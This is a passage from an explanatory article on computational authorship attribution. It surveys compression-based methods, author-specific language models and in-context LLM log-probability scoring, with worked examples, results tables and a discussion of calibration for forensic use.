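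That advantage is hard to see in the Italian corpus. *Authorship Analysis based on Data Compression* (Cerra, Datcu and Reinartz, 2014) lists an accuracy of 95.4% for both cross-parsing and the relative-entropy method of Benedetto and colleagues. That figure matches 83 correct texts out of 87 but no whole number out of 90, so it probably comes from the smaller version of the corpus. Cerra and colleagues' own method, which counts the word sequences two texts share, got 88 of 90 right. With so few texts, a difference of two or three percentage points is only a couple of books.

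### Prediction by partial matching

Prediction by partial matching (PPM) is a compression method that works much more like a language model. It gives a probability to every possible next character by counting what followed the last few characters when they appeared before, then passes these probabilities to an arithmetic coder.

Suppose "whil" occurs ten times in one candidate's sample, followed nine times by *e* (*while*) and once by *s* (*whilst*). If the disputed text has *whilst*, encoding the *s* takes about 3.3 bits with this candidate's sample and about 0.15 bits with that of a candidate who has the opposite habit. PPM uses a form of smoothing, so it gives each letter a little less probability than these counts imply and reserves some for characters that have not yet followed "whil". When one of those appears, PPM encodes a special "escape" symbol and tries the shorter context "hil",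 then "il", and so on.

Attribution with PPM compares likelihoods under a small character-level model for each candidate. The model can use every earlier occurrence of a context, whereas an LZ77 pointer uses a single match. Adaptation is still a problem if the program keeps updating its counts as it reads the disputed text, but an investigator can freeze the counts at the end of the candidate's sample.

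### Normalised compression distance

Extra bytes depend on the length of the disputed text, so they are hard to compare from one case to another. Normalised compression distance (NCD) is a score that usually lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{NCD}=\frac{C_{\text{joined}}-C_{\text{smaller}}}{C_{\text{larger}}}$$

Each $C$ is a compressed size. $C_{\text{joined}}$ is the size of the two texts compressed together, and the other two are the smaller and larger of their sizes when compressed separately. Any compressor can be used. The distance is close to 0 if the texts are identical, because the joined file is hardly larger than either alone, and close to 1 if they have nothing in common, because joining them saves no space.

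Suppose the disputed text compresses to 4,000 bytes by itself, and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Known text alone | With disputed text | Extra bytes | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 13,400 | 3,400 | 0.940 |
| B | 10,000 | 13,600 | 3,600 | 0.960 |
| C | 20,000 | 23,300 | 3,300 | 0.965 |

For A, the distance is (13,400 − 4,000) / 10,000. A and B have samples of the same size, so both measures rank A ahead of B. C has the fewest extra bytes but the largest distance. When the sample is the larger file, NCD is 1 minus the bytes saved by joining the texts, divided by the size of the compressed sample. Joining saves 700 bytes for C and 600 for A, but the formula divides C's saving by 20,000 and A's by 10,000. Neither ranking is obviously right, since C may have the fewest extra bytes only because its larger sample offers more text to match. An investigator can avoid the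 problem by cutting the samples to the same size.

NCD approximates an ideal distance based on the length of the shortest program that produces each text. Nobody can compute that length in general, so NCD uses the size of a real compressor's output instead. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* argues that this substitution fails for long texts when the compressor is LZ77. Once the compressor has adapted to the second text, the first no longer helps compress it, so the distance approaches 1 regardless of who wrote the texts.

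Results with NCD have been uneven. On the 90 Italian texts, Cerra and colleagues found accuracies between 93.3% and 96.7%, depending on the compressor. NCD did much worse on a task from PAN, a series of text forensics competitions. The task had 14 disputed texts and 14 authors, with two known texts for each author. NCD attributed 2 of the disputed texts correctly, while the best competitors got 13. Cerra and colleagues say that real compressors' limited memory accounts for some of NCD's weakness, but they don't show that it caused this failure.

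### The dispute over zipping

"Language Trees and Zipping" appeared in *Physical Review Letters* and received a good deal of press coverage, which annoyed people who already worked on text classification. The idea wasn't new. Puglisi and colleagues, who include the three original authors, acknowledge that in 1995 Loewenstern and colleagues had appended and compressed files to compare DNA sequences, and that Dmitry Khmelev had already used the method to identify authors.

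Khmelev was also one of the critics. In *On an Application of Relative Entropy*, he and Teahan pointed out that the proposed "distance" can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence. This happens when *b* compresses better with a text by somebody else than with another text by its own author. They were right that the quantity isn't a distance, but this doesn't invalidate attribution, which only ranks the candidates by extra bytes. A negative value does mean, however, that the ranking has put the wrong text ahead of that particular text by the right author.

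The objection about accuracy is more serious. Khmelev and Teahan cite a test with 82 authors and one disputed text from each. A first-order Markov chain, which predicts each letter from the one before it, identified 69 of the authors, and gzip identified 50. The Markov chain was also much faster.

In *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping*, Goodman compared zipping with naive Bayes at identifying which of 20 newsgroups a message came from. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in a category and multiplies the words' probabilities as if the words were independent. On 192 test messages, naive Bayes made 26 errors and zipping made 91. Naive Bayes took 5 minutes, and zipping took 85.

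In *On J. Goodman's comment to Language Trees and Zipping*, Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto objected that Goodman had tested classification by subject, which their original paper had not reported. They then used gzip to classify 200 randomly chosen messages by subject and got 173 right, or 86.5%, almost exactly the accuracy of Goodman's naive Bayes. They accepted that compression was slower, but thought researchers should first find out which method was most accurate across many problems before considering speed.

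The two results for gzip, 53% and 86.5%, are too far apart to be due to chance. Gzip's window, which covers only the last 32,768 characters, probably explains most of the gap. Comparing 192 messages with each of the roughly 18,600 training messages would take over 3.5 million compressions, far too many for a 2002 computer to finish in 85 minutes, so Goodman presumably joined all the messages from each newsgroup into one file. Gzip could then use only the end of each file. The reply compared messages with individual reference texts, which gzip could use more fully.

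A later exchange supports this explanation. Khmelev and Teahan write in *Comment on Reply of Benedetto et al* that the physicists reported newsgroup accuracies of 60% with one joined file per category and 85% with separate files. Khmelev and Teahan suspected that these figures came from a small sample and gave them little weight. On their own 82 authors, separate files raised gzip's score only from 50 to 53, while the Markov chain scored 69.

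Gzip was not as bad as Goodman's test implied, but the critics were right that it was a poor choice for authorship attribution. Their preferred methods also choose the category under which a text is most probable, so the dispute was over which predictor to use and did not challenge the principle of attribution by prediction.

### Verification by compression

Verification requires a threshold, so the scale of the score matters more than it does in a ranking. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2017), in *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models*, join all of a candidate's known texts into one file and compute a dissimilarity score between that file and the disputed text. They use training cases to set the threshold at the score where wrongly accepting an author and wrongly rejecting one are equally common. A disputed text that scores below the threshold is attributed to the candidate.

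To choose a method, they tried five compressors and three measures on four sets of English training cases from PAN. They scored each combination by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-author case gets a lower dissimilarity than a randomly chosen different-author case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best combination was a version of PPM with a measure known as compression-based cosine:

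$$\mathrm{CBC}=1-\frac{C_{\text{smaller}}+C_{\text{larger}}-C_{\text{joined}}}{\sqrt{C_{\text{smaller}}\,C_{\text{larger}}}}$$

The numerator is the number of bytes saved by joining the texts. NCD divides the same saving by the larger compressed size, which penalises a long sample more heavily. In the invented example above, CBC is 0.905 for A, 0.922 for C and 0.937 for B, so C moves ahead of B.

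The formula applied to the file sizes mattered more here than the compressor, although Kasturi and Markov (2022), in *Text Ranking and Classification using Data Compression*, say that the success of such methods depends on the compression tool. PPM with CBC had an average AUC of 0.738. Replacing PPM with gzip lowered it to 0.726, while keeping PPM and going back to NCD lowered it to 0.651.

Halvani and colleagues then tested the method on the evaluation cases from past competitions. The PAN 2015 set has 500 pairs of short texts made from dialogue in plays. The texts average 536 words, and the two in each pair differ in topic. The method was right on 75.4% of the pairs, with an AUC of 0.802. Only the winning entry, a recurrent neural network, did better, with an AUC of 0.811, but it took almost 22 hours to run, compared with 7 seconds for the compressor. The compression method solved some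 cases with texts of under 1,600 bytes, perhaps 300 words. However, Halvani and colleagues count only 83 different documents in the set, so the 500 results are far from independent.

The method also ranked among the top three on a 2014 set of horror stories written in imitation of H. P. Lovecraft, where a shared genre and vocabulary make content less useful for telling authors apart. On student essays from the same year, it finished one place above the competition's baseline. It had already performed poorly on the training essays, where the chosen combination had an AUC of 0.545 and none of the fifteen combinations exceeded 0.587. Halvani and colleagues checked whether the essays were too short or had too little vocabulary in common, and found that neither explained the failure.

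## How well do models trained on single authors recognise them?

The recurrent neural network that narrowly beat compression at PAN 2015 also compared log-losses, but computed them with a trained language model instead of a file compressor. Training can go over a candidate's writing many times and can start from a model that already predicts the language well.

With one author-specific model per candidate, attribution takes four steps:

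1. Collect known writing by each candidate.
2. Train one language model on each candidate's writing, using the same settings for all of them. Training can begin from scratch or from an existing general model, in which case it is called fine-tuning.
3. Compute the perplexity of the disputed text under each model.
4. Choose the candidate whose model gives the lowest perplexity.

To measure accuracy, researchers keep some of each candidate's texts out of training and treat them as disputed.

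### Character models

In 2003, Peng, Schuurmans and colleagues followed these steps with n-gram models in *Language Independent Authorship Attribution using Character Level Language Models*. Like PPM, these models predict each character from the previous few. Working with characters also avoids dividing Chinese text into words, which is itself difficult.

Peng and colleagues took their Greek texts from a weekly newspaper and tested two sets of ten authors, one of scholars and one of journalists, with ten training texts and ten test texts per author. Their method correctly attributed 90% of the scholars' articles and 74% of the journalists', compared with 70% and 72% for an earlier method that relied on linguistic analysis. Accuracy was 98% for eight English authors and 94% for eight Chinese martial-arts novelists, but Peng and colleagues warn that both sets may be easy. The English authors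 include Shakespeare and Dickens, who wrote more than two centuries apart. The reported accuracies are also the best from several context lengths and smoothing methods tried on the test texts, so they are probably a little too high.

The errors on the journalists were very uneven. The method attributed 20 of the 100 test articles to one writer, who had written only nine of those 20. Peng and colleagues suspect genre, since the journalists wrote everything from news reports to editorials. Unequal amounts of training text may also explain the errors, by leaving some authors with poorly fitted models. The writer credited with 20 articles had the most training text of the ten, about 78,000 characters. The journalist with the least, about 36,000, had only three of ten articles correctly attributed. Among the scholars, too, the one with the least training text had the worst result, with four of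 ten correct.

The smoothing method made little difference in most cases. It changes the perplexities in much the same way for every candidate, so the ranking usually stays the same.

### A network shared between authors

The PAN 2015 task provided only a few thousand characters of known writing per author. A neural network trained on so little text would memorise it and predict other text badly. Bagnall (2015), in *Author identification using multi-headed recurrent neural networks*, solved this by using one network and sharing most of it across the authors.

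A recurrent network reads a text one character at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. An output layer turns the summary into probabilities for the next character. Bagnall trained one recurrent layer on all the authors in a language and gave each author a separate output layer. The shared layer learns the language in general, so each output layer only has to learn how one author's habits differ. At first, each character also had a small chance of being used to train the other authors' output layers. This chance shrank as training went on, so the output layers began as models of the whole group and then specialised.

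The competition was a verification task, so Bagnall had to decide whether a score was good enough. Because some texts are hard to predict whoever wrote them, he subtracted each disputed text's average cross-entropy across all the authors' output layers from its scores. Then, for each author, he ranked the disputed texts from all the problems and treated a high-ranking text as probably the author's own. The other authors in the competition's data stood in for "any other writer". He set the threshold at the middle of the ranking because the rules stated that exactly half the answers were "yes", a proportion no investigator would know in a real case.

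Bagnall's system came first overall, with an AUC of 0.81 in English, 0.88 in Greek and 0.89 in Spanish. It came seventh in Dutch, with an AUC of 0.70. Bagnall attributes the Dutch result to the known and disputed texts belonging to very different genres, although competitors could not see the test data to check.

A mistake during development suggests that the network's predictive ability contributed little. Bagnall accidentally ran some tests with the recurrent layer switched off, which left each author's model with only individual character frequencies. On the training problems, this version had an AUC of 0.91 in Spanish and 0.85 in English, one of his best English results. He called this "humiliating for the RNN" and concluded that how the scores were interpreted probably mattered more than how well the network predicted. A few thousand characters may be too little text for a model to learn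 much more about an author than character frequencies.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 for each candidate

Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, started with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each candidate's writing for 100 passes. GPT-2's original training supplied the general patterns of English, which Bagnall's author models got from a shared layer.

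Starting from a common model also reduces the risk from contamination, which would occur if GPT-2 had seen some of the test texts in its original training. Huang and colleagues think this is unlikely for their data, and they point out that any such exposure would be the same for every candidate's model, since all of them started as copies of the same GPT-2.

The method was tested on blogs, news articles (CCAT50), articles from the *Guardian*, and film reviews. The table compares its accuracy with that of three alternatives. The n-gram classifier is trained to distinguish the authors using counts of short sequences. BERT is a pretrained language model that uses the words on both sides of each position, here with a classifier added. Accuracy is calculated for each author and then averaged, so that prolific authors don't dominate it.

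| | Blogs50 | CCAT50 | Guardian | IMDB62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 50 | 13 | 62 |
| Tokens per candidate | 162,000 | 50,000 | 36,000 | 348,000 |
| Average tokens per text | 122 | 506 | 1,052 | 349 |
| One GPT-2 per author | 83.6% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| N-gram classifier | 72.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 98.8% |
| BERT classifier | 75.0% | 65.7% | 84.2% | 98.8% |
| PPM | 72.2% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 95.9% |

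Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time on the blogs and the CCAT50 news. Averaged over the four collections, the author-specific models scored 88.1%, slightly above the n-gram classifier's 87.0% and about seven points above PPM. PPM also attributes by likelihood, so the comparison with PPM is a fairer measure of what a better language model contributes.

The author-specific models outperformed the n-gram classifier on the two collections with the most writing per candidate and did worse on the two with the least. Huang and colleagues say that their method's advantage is clearest on short texts, but the amount of training text could also explain the pattern. The collections with the most writing per candidate also have the shortest texts, so these four collections can't separate the two explanations. In the *Guardian* collection, accuracy was lowest, at 60%, for the author with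 the fewest tokens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all four collections offer far more known writing than many real cases do, and that the effect of having less still needs testing.

Accuracy varied widely between authors. It was at least 80% for 38 of the 50 bloggers and 31 of the 50 CCAT50 journalists, but only 39% for the hardest blogger and 14% for the hardest journalist. The true author was among the top five candidates at least 93% of the time in every collection. But in the worst 1% of cases on CCAT50, the true author ranked 29th or lower, compared with 8th or lower for the n-gram classifier.

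Huang and colleagues say their figures are averages over five random splits of the texts, with 80% used for training. The published results for individual CCAT50 authors don't quite fit this. All fifty are multiples of 2%, as a single test set of 50 articles per author would produce. The overall figures for the blogs and CCAT50 are also identical to those in the 2024 preprint. The accuracies may well be right, but their small standard errors are weaker evidence of stability than they appear.

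### How much text the fine-tuned models need

The preprint *ALMs* (2024) also tested shortened texts. On the blogs, 20 tokens were enough for 60% accuracy and 40 tokens for 70%. On CCAT50, the same accuracies required 70 and 400 tokens.

Picking one author out of 50 takes about 5.6 bits of evidence. If 20 tokens usually provide that much for the bloggers, they differ by roughly 0.28 bits per token, over five times the 0.05 bits in the earlier example of two similar authors. For the journalists, the same evidence usually takes 70 tokens, so they differ by about 0.08 bits per token. These are rough estimates, and they include differences in subject matter as well as style. According to the preprint, topical patterns in both collections may have raised the scores.

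Accuracy on the news articles took 330 extra tokens to rise from 60% to 70%, and it reached only 74.9% on full-length articles. If chance variation were the only difficulty, accuracy should keep climbing steadily with more text. For some journalists, another journalist's model probably predicts their articles at least as well as their own model does, so more text doesn't help. The journalist with 14% accuracy wrote longer articles than average for the collection, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

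### Evidence from individual tokens

Huang and colleagues also use the models to show which tokens favour which candidate. For each token, they take its log-loss under one candidate's model and subtract its average log-loss under the other candidates' models. A negative result is evidence for that candidate, and a positive one is evidence against.

In one correctly attributed blog post, the author writes DON'T in capitals. GPT-2 splits the word into several tokens, and *DON* is evidence for the true author because some bloggers use capitals for emphasis more than others. The final *T* provides almost no evidence, since any model will give it a high probability after *DON* and an apostrophe.

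The same post shows that a word's value as evidence depends on the list of candidates. The word *bored* counts in the true author's favour when compared with the average of the other 49 bloggers, but against the true author when compared with the runner-up alone, because the runner-up's model gives it an even higher probability. An expert in court could use this kind of breakdown to explain an attribution, or to challenge one that rests on a few tokens about a shared subject.

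### Eight novelists

Stropkay and colleagues tested the idea with much longer texts and fewer candidates: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each novelist, they trained a much smaller network with GPT-2's design from scratch, so each model learned English entirely from that novelist's writing.

For each author, the researchers held out one book at random and trained a model on 643,041 tokens from the others. That is how much text Fitzgerald, who has the least to spare, has left without his longest book. The training text consisted of a continuous passage from each remaining book, with longer passages from longer books. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices, for a total of 80 models.

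The author's own model gave the held-out book the lowest loss every time. This is weaker evidence than success on 80 different books would be, because books were reused. Twain, for example, has only six books in the collection, so some of them must have been held out more than once.

Perfect accuracy is also easier to achieve on whole books than on short texts. Choosing among eight candidates takes only 3 bits, and even if two authors differed by just 0.05 bits per token, a book of 50,000 tokens would supply about 2,500 bits. Chance variation could hardly produce a wrong answer at that length, so a mistake would almost have to come from a badly fitted model. The experiment therefore tests whether the true author's fitted model has a lower cross-entropy than each rival's, which theory doesn't settle. With over 600,000 tokens of training text per author, it did. The result doesn't show how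 often the method would work on a letter, or for a candidate who left only a few pages.

### Stopping at the same loss

Stropkay and colleagues stopped training each model once its average loss on its own training text fell to 3.0 nats per token, a perplexity of about 20. Some authors are easier to learn than others, so after a fixed number of passes, one model might fit its author closely while another was still learning basic spelling. Differences in training could then look like differences between authors. Stopping at the same loss makes the models about equally good at predicting their own training text.

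This doesn't make them equally good at predicting new text. A model trained on repetitive prose reaches 3.0 sooner, so it gets less training and may end up worse at English in general. Stropkay and colleagues chose the threshold by reading samples from the Baum and Thompson models and judging when the quality was good enough. The perfect score suggests that any remaining imbalance was too small to change the ranking for these eight authors.

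### A distance between authors

The losses also provide a measure of how different two authors are. Let $L_j(i)$ be the average loss of author *j*'s model on held-out writing by author *i*. Stropkay and colleagues define the stylometric distance between the two as

$$d(i,j)=\tfrac12\Big(\big[L_j(i)-L_j(j)\big]+\big[L_i(j)-L_i(i)\big]\Big)$$

Each bracket is how much higher a model's loss is on the other author's writing than on its own author's. Suppose A's model has a loss of 3.4 on A's writing and 3.9 on B's, while B's model has a loss of 3.5 on B's writing and 4.1 on A's. The brackets are 0.5 and 0.6, and the distance is 0.55 nats.

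A single bracket would be a poor measure because it compares two different texts, and one may be harder for any model to predict. Adding the brackets removes this problem, because the four terms can be regrouped as the extra loss from using the wrong model on A's writing (4.1 − 3.4) plus the extra loss from using the wrong model on B's (3.9 − 3.5). The average is again 0.55. If both models were perfect, the distance would be the average of the two KL divergences, which is 0.30 bits for the authors who differed only in writing *big* or *large*.

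By this measure, Baum and Thompson are relatively close and Austen and Thompson are far apart. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses a similar distance for computer code. It trains an n-gram model on the code of each human or AI author and groups the authors by how much worse each model predicts other authors' code than its own author's.

### The fifteenth Oz book

Baum and Thompson are close because both wrote Oz books. Baum wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and its early sequels, and Thompson continued the series after Baum's death. The fifteenth book, *The Royal Book of Oz*, appeared under Baum's name in 1921, but scholars now generally credit it to Thompson.

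Stropkay and colleagues computed the book's loss under models trained on each writer's undisputed Oz books. Thompson's model had the lower loss, which agrees with earlier stylometric work. The shared setting makes this a better test than separating Austen from Wells, since both models have learned to predict names like Dorothy and the Emerald City.

The models might have relied on something specific to each writer's Oz stories, such as favourite characters. Stropkay and colleagues tested this with one book by each writer from outside the series, and both times the correct author's model had the lower loss. This suggests that the models didn't rely only on features of the Oz stories, though two books are limited evidence. The method can't detect a book that both writers worked on, because it has to assign the whole text to one of them.

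### Larger lists and missing candidates

Stropkay and colleagues note that using one model per author may require too much computation when there are hundreds or thousands of candidates. The computation needed to train the models and to score a disputed text both grow in proportion to the number of candidates. But because the models are independent, an investigator can add a candidate without retraining the others.

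Neither Stropkay and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested texts by authors missing from the list. A simple limit on perplexity wouldn't reliably catch them, because a high value might only mean that the text is unusual. Bagnall's correction for difficult texts might help, but it needs a group of other authors to compare against.

Neither experiment included writers who were trying to disguise their style or imitate someone else's. Stropkay and colleagues suggest that such writers might fool a language model more easily than they would fool methods based on habits that are hard to fake.

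Huang and colleagues give a stronger reason than convenience for using separate models. They compared their method with several others, including an earlier system that, like Bagnall's, has one shared model with a separate output for each author. That system, which uses BERT, came last on all four collections, with an average accuracy of 72.4%. They concluded that differences between authors seem "far too complex to be captured by a single LLM".

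More recent results make that conclusion doubtful. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a single LLM to name the author of a text from a fixed list, while suppressing some of the model's internal information about content. Mistral-7B reached 86.8% on CCAT50 and 85.7% on Blogs50, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 80.4% and 83.8%.

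These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two groups may have divided the texts differently and Wang and colleagues did not test author-specific models. The LLMs that Wang and colleagues used are also about 60 times larger than Huang and colleagues' GPT-2, although fifty copies of that GPT-2 have about 6 billion parameters in total, which is similar to the size of one LLM. Without the step that suppresses content, the Llama classifier scored only 65.3% on the blogs, well below the fifty small models. A single model can evidently distinguish 50 authors, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs on texts labelled by author, and ordinary next-token prediction does not require such labels.

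## How can one general model compare authors from samples in its prompt?

An LLM needs no author labels, and no further training of any kind, if the investigator puts a writing sample in its prompt. This is in-context conditioning, and it uses the same general model for every candidate:

1. Put a writing sample by one candidate in the prompt, followed by the disputed text.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the disputed text, leaving out those of the sample.
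3. Do the same with a sample from each of the other candidates.
4. Choose the candidate whose sample gives the disputed text the highest total.

The same logic applies to counting the extra bytes gzip needs to compress a disputed text after a candidate's known text. But gzip has to build its whole model of English from the sample, whereas an LLM starts with a very good one, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to the author.

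### From a sample to an author

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, derive the method from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the disputed text and $s_a$ a sample by candidate *a*. The investigator wants $P(x\mid a)$, the probability that *a* would write $x$. The LLM can only supply $P(x\mid s_a)$, the probability of $x$ after the sample. Summing over every author *c* who might have written the sample connects the two:

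$$P(x\mid s_a)=\sum_c P(x\mid c,s_a)\,P(c\mid s_a)=\sum_c P(x\mid c)\,P(c\mid s_a)$$

The second equality assumes that texts are independent given their author, so once you know who wrote $x$, the sample doesn't help you predict it. Two letters about the same illness would break this assumption, because the first makes the medical words in the second more likely even when you know the author.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the sample identifies its author. Then $P(c\mid s_a)$ is 1 for *a* and 0 for every other author, and the sum reduces to $P(x\mid a)$, so the LLM's probability can replace $P(x\mid a)$ in Bayes' rule.

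A single film review can't rule out every other writer, but the remaining uncertainty has a limited effect. Suppose that after reading the sample, an ideal predictor gives a probability of 20% to *a* and spreads the rest over similar writers. Then $P(x\mid s_a)$ is at least a fifth of $P(x\mid a)$, so having only a small sample lowers the log-probability of the whole disputed text by at most 2.3 bits, however long the text is.

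Real LLMs fall well short of this ideal. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter LLM imitate 50 bloggers, with five of the blogger's posts in each prompt. On a standard measure of authorial similarity, the generated posts matched the blogger's real ones less closely than posts by two different people match each other. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that LLMs given samples struggle to reproduce the styles of everyday writers. The model's distribution after reading a sample is therefore not a good copy of $P_a$, but attribution can still work because it only requires the right author's sample to help predict the text more than anyone else's does.

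### Ten candidates with one text each

Hu and colleagues tested the method on film reviews from IMDb62, which has 1,000 reviews by each of 62 people, and on a large collection of blog posts. For each trial they drew ten authors at random and took one text by each as the sample. The disputed text was another text by one of the ten. Each experiment had 100 trials.

With the LLM Llama-3-70B, the true author came first in 85% of trials on reviews and 82% on blogs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The standard error is almost four percentage points, so the difference between reviews and blogs could easily be due to chance.

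The separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 were almost always right on IMDb62, but they were trained on roughly a thousand times as much known writing per reviewer. Fine-tuning isn't realistic for an investigator who has only a single page by each suspect.

Accuracy on the reviews fell to 76% with 50 candidates, a fairly gentle decline for a list five times as long. This is what we would expect if the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The chances of finding the true author in first place, in the top two and in the top five all fell by about the same amount between 10 and 50 candidates, although Hu and colleagues describe the top-two and top-five results as more stable. The true author was in the top five in 98% of trials with 10 candidates and 87% with 50.

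Hu and colleagues put the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" between the sample and the disputed text. Without it, accuracy on the reviews dropped from 85% to 70%. Reviews by different people often appear one after another on a web page, so without the sentence the model presumably has to allow for a change of author, and the sample influences its predictions less. More elaborate instructions, such as to disregard topic or focus on grammar, gave accuracies between 83% and 87%, too close to 85% to show any real effect.

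Some groups of bloggers were easier to tell apart. Accuracy was 89% when all the candidates were women and 77% when all were men. It was 90% for bloggers aged 13 to 17 and 80% for those aged 35 to 44. Hu and colleagues suggest that the easier groups have more distinctive styles, but differences in what people write about could also explain the results.

The method also takes little compute, because the model reads one prompt per candidate and doesn't have to generate anything. Each prompt contains only one sample, so the investigator can compare any number of candidates. Asking an LLM to say which candidate wrote a text usually means fitting all their samples into one prompt. That approach has been much less accurate, reaching at most 43.3% in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026).

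### Odds of 446 to 1

Hu and colleagues print one comparison in full. The disputed text is a review, about 320 words long, of a documentary on the French lawyer Jacques Vergès. One candidate's sample is a review of a Tina Fey comedy, and the other's is a review of a film about Watergate. The disputed text has a log-probability of −958.41 after the comedy review and −964.51 after the Watergate review, so the method correctly picks the author of the comedy review. A film about Watergate is arguably closer in subject to a documentary about a political lawyer, so shared subject matter probably didn't decide this case.

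The difference is 6.10 nats, or 8.8 bits. Since $e^{6.10}$ is about 446, the odds at face value are 446 to 1. If these were the only two candidates and equally likely beforehand, the probability of a correct attribution would be 99.8%.

That is almost certainly too confident. The two totals differ by only 0.6%, and a sample could produce a lead of that size for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as being longer or more like a typical film review. Both assumptions behind the derivation are also only approximately true. Hu and colleagues report how often the true author ranks near the top, but not how often a lead of a given size is correct, so we can't check the figure of 446 to 1 against their results.

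*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) shows how misleading such totals can be. It studies LambdaG, a verification method from *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LambdaG replaces most content words with their parts of speech, then takes the ratio of each token's probability under an n-gram model of the candidate to its probability under models of other writers. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. Across twelve collections of text, many scores were between 50 and 100 and the highest was over 3,300, on a scale where 4 means odds of 10,000 to 1.

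LambdaG's raw scores were mostly positive when the candidate was the author and negative otherwise, so they were useful for deciding yes or no. Read as odds, however, they did worse than a method that always gives even odds. That method scores 1 on the standard cost measure, where lower is better, and LambdaG's raw scores were above 1 on every collection.

Barlow and colleagues think the main cause of LambdaG's overconfidence is repetition, since it counts each recurrence of a habit as fresh evidence. Their example is Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. LambdaG would count every one in his favour. An LLM adapts as it reads, so the tenth semicolon should count for much less, but nobody can tell from the log-probabilities alone how much overconfidence remains.

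The usual solution is calibration, in which the investigator scores many pairs of texts whose authorship is known and fits a straight line that turns raw scores into realistic log-odds. With a made-up slope of 0.3 and an intercept of zero, Hu and colleagues' 6.10 nats would become 1.83, or odds of about 6 to 1. The known pairs should resemble the case being investigated, which is difficult if the disputed text is, say, a threatening letter.

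Barlow and colleagues tried to do without such pairs. The better of their corrections multiplies the score by the number of words that occur exactly once in the disputed text, divided by the text's length. This reduces the scores of repetitive texts the most. It beat the fitted line in about 45% of tests, but they tested it only on LambdaG, so it may not work for an LLM's log-probabilities.

Calibration matters most in court. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, says that Hu and colleagues' probabilistic approach fits well with how forensic experts are supposed to weigh evidence. But he notes that US federal judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. An accuracy of 85% on film reviews doesn't establish the error rate for ransom notes.

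### Supplying the content separately

Most of the log-loss in the Vergès example has little to do with the reviewer. The model had to predict names like Klaus Barbie and Pol Pot, which are hard to guess after either sample. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) try to remove this noise by telling the model in advance what the disputed text is about.

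They first have an LLM paraphrase both the known and the disputed text in the plainest style it can manage. A second LLM then gets a prompt with four parts: the plain version of the known text, the known text itself, the plain version of the disputed text, and finally the disputed text. The first two parts are an example of how to turn plain prose into the candidate's prose. The score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the last part:

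$$\mathrm{score}(x\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\log P\big(x\mid N(s),\,s,\,N(x)\big)$$

Here $N(s)$ and $N(x)$ are the plain versions, and $n$ is the number of tokens in $x$. If the plain version already mentions Klaus Barbie, the name is easy to predict, and more of the remaining uncertainty is about wording. The plain version may preserve some of the author's own phrases, but every candidate's prompt includes the same $N(x)$, so this doesn't favour any of them.

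Miralles-González and colleagues also tried verification without the plain versions, which turns the task back into ordinary continuation. Performance changed little, and sometimes improved, when texts by the same author tended to share a topic, but it dropped sharply when they didn't.

The paraphrase doesn't have to be plain, however. Simply asking for a paraphrase worked about as well in verification. Asking for one in the style of Shakespeare was usually a little worse, but on one collection of fan fiction it raised the attribution accuracy of the largest model tested from 70% to 78%. Giving the model the content in wording other than the author's seems to be what matters.

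### Comparing scores between disputed texts

To attribute a text to one author from a closed list, Miralles-González and colleagues average the scores over each candidate's known texts and choose the candidate with the highest average. Every score is for the same disputed text, so no correction is necessary.

For an open list, they correct for difficult texts much as Bagnall did, by subtracting the disputed text's average score across all the known texts. They also divide by the standard deviation. The threshold for "none of these" then depends on how far the best candidate stands out from the others.

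Verification has no other candidates to provide an average. Miralles-González and colleagues tried two substitutes:

- They score the disputed text with its plain version but no example, and subtract that from the score with the candidate's example. This measures how much the candidate's writing helps compared with having no sample.
- They score the disputed text with each of ten other texts from the same kind of source, and subtract the highest of those scores. The candidate's writing has to help more than all ten, which makes verification resemble attribution with eleven candidates.

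In both cases they also swap the two texts, predicting the known one from the disputed one, and average the results. Neither correction determines the threshold, so they set it using 2,000 pairs of known authorship. The method needs no training on labelled authors, but the verification experiments used some labels.

A threshold chosen on one collection usually worked reasonably well on others. The main exception was a set of fan fiction with much longer texts, and length explained only part of the problem.

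### Results against trained style embeddings

The main comparison is with style embeddings, which are networks trained on many texts labelled by author. They turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The table gives the attribution accuracy of the largest model Miralles-González and colleagues used for this task, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and of the best of seven style embeddings on each test.

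| Test | Candidates | Style transfer score | Best style embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails, English | 26 or 72 | 21.5% | 19.8% |
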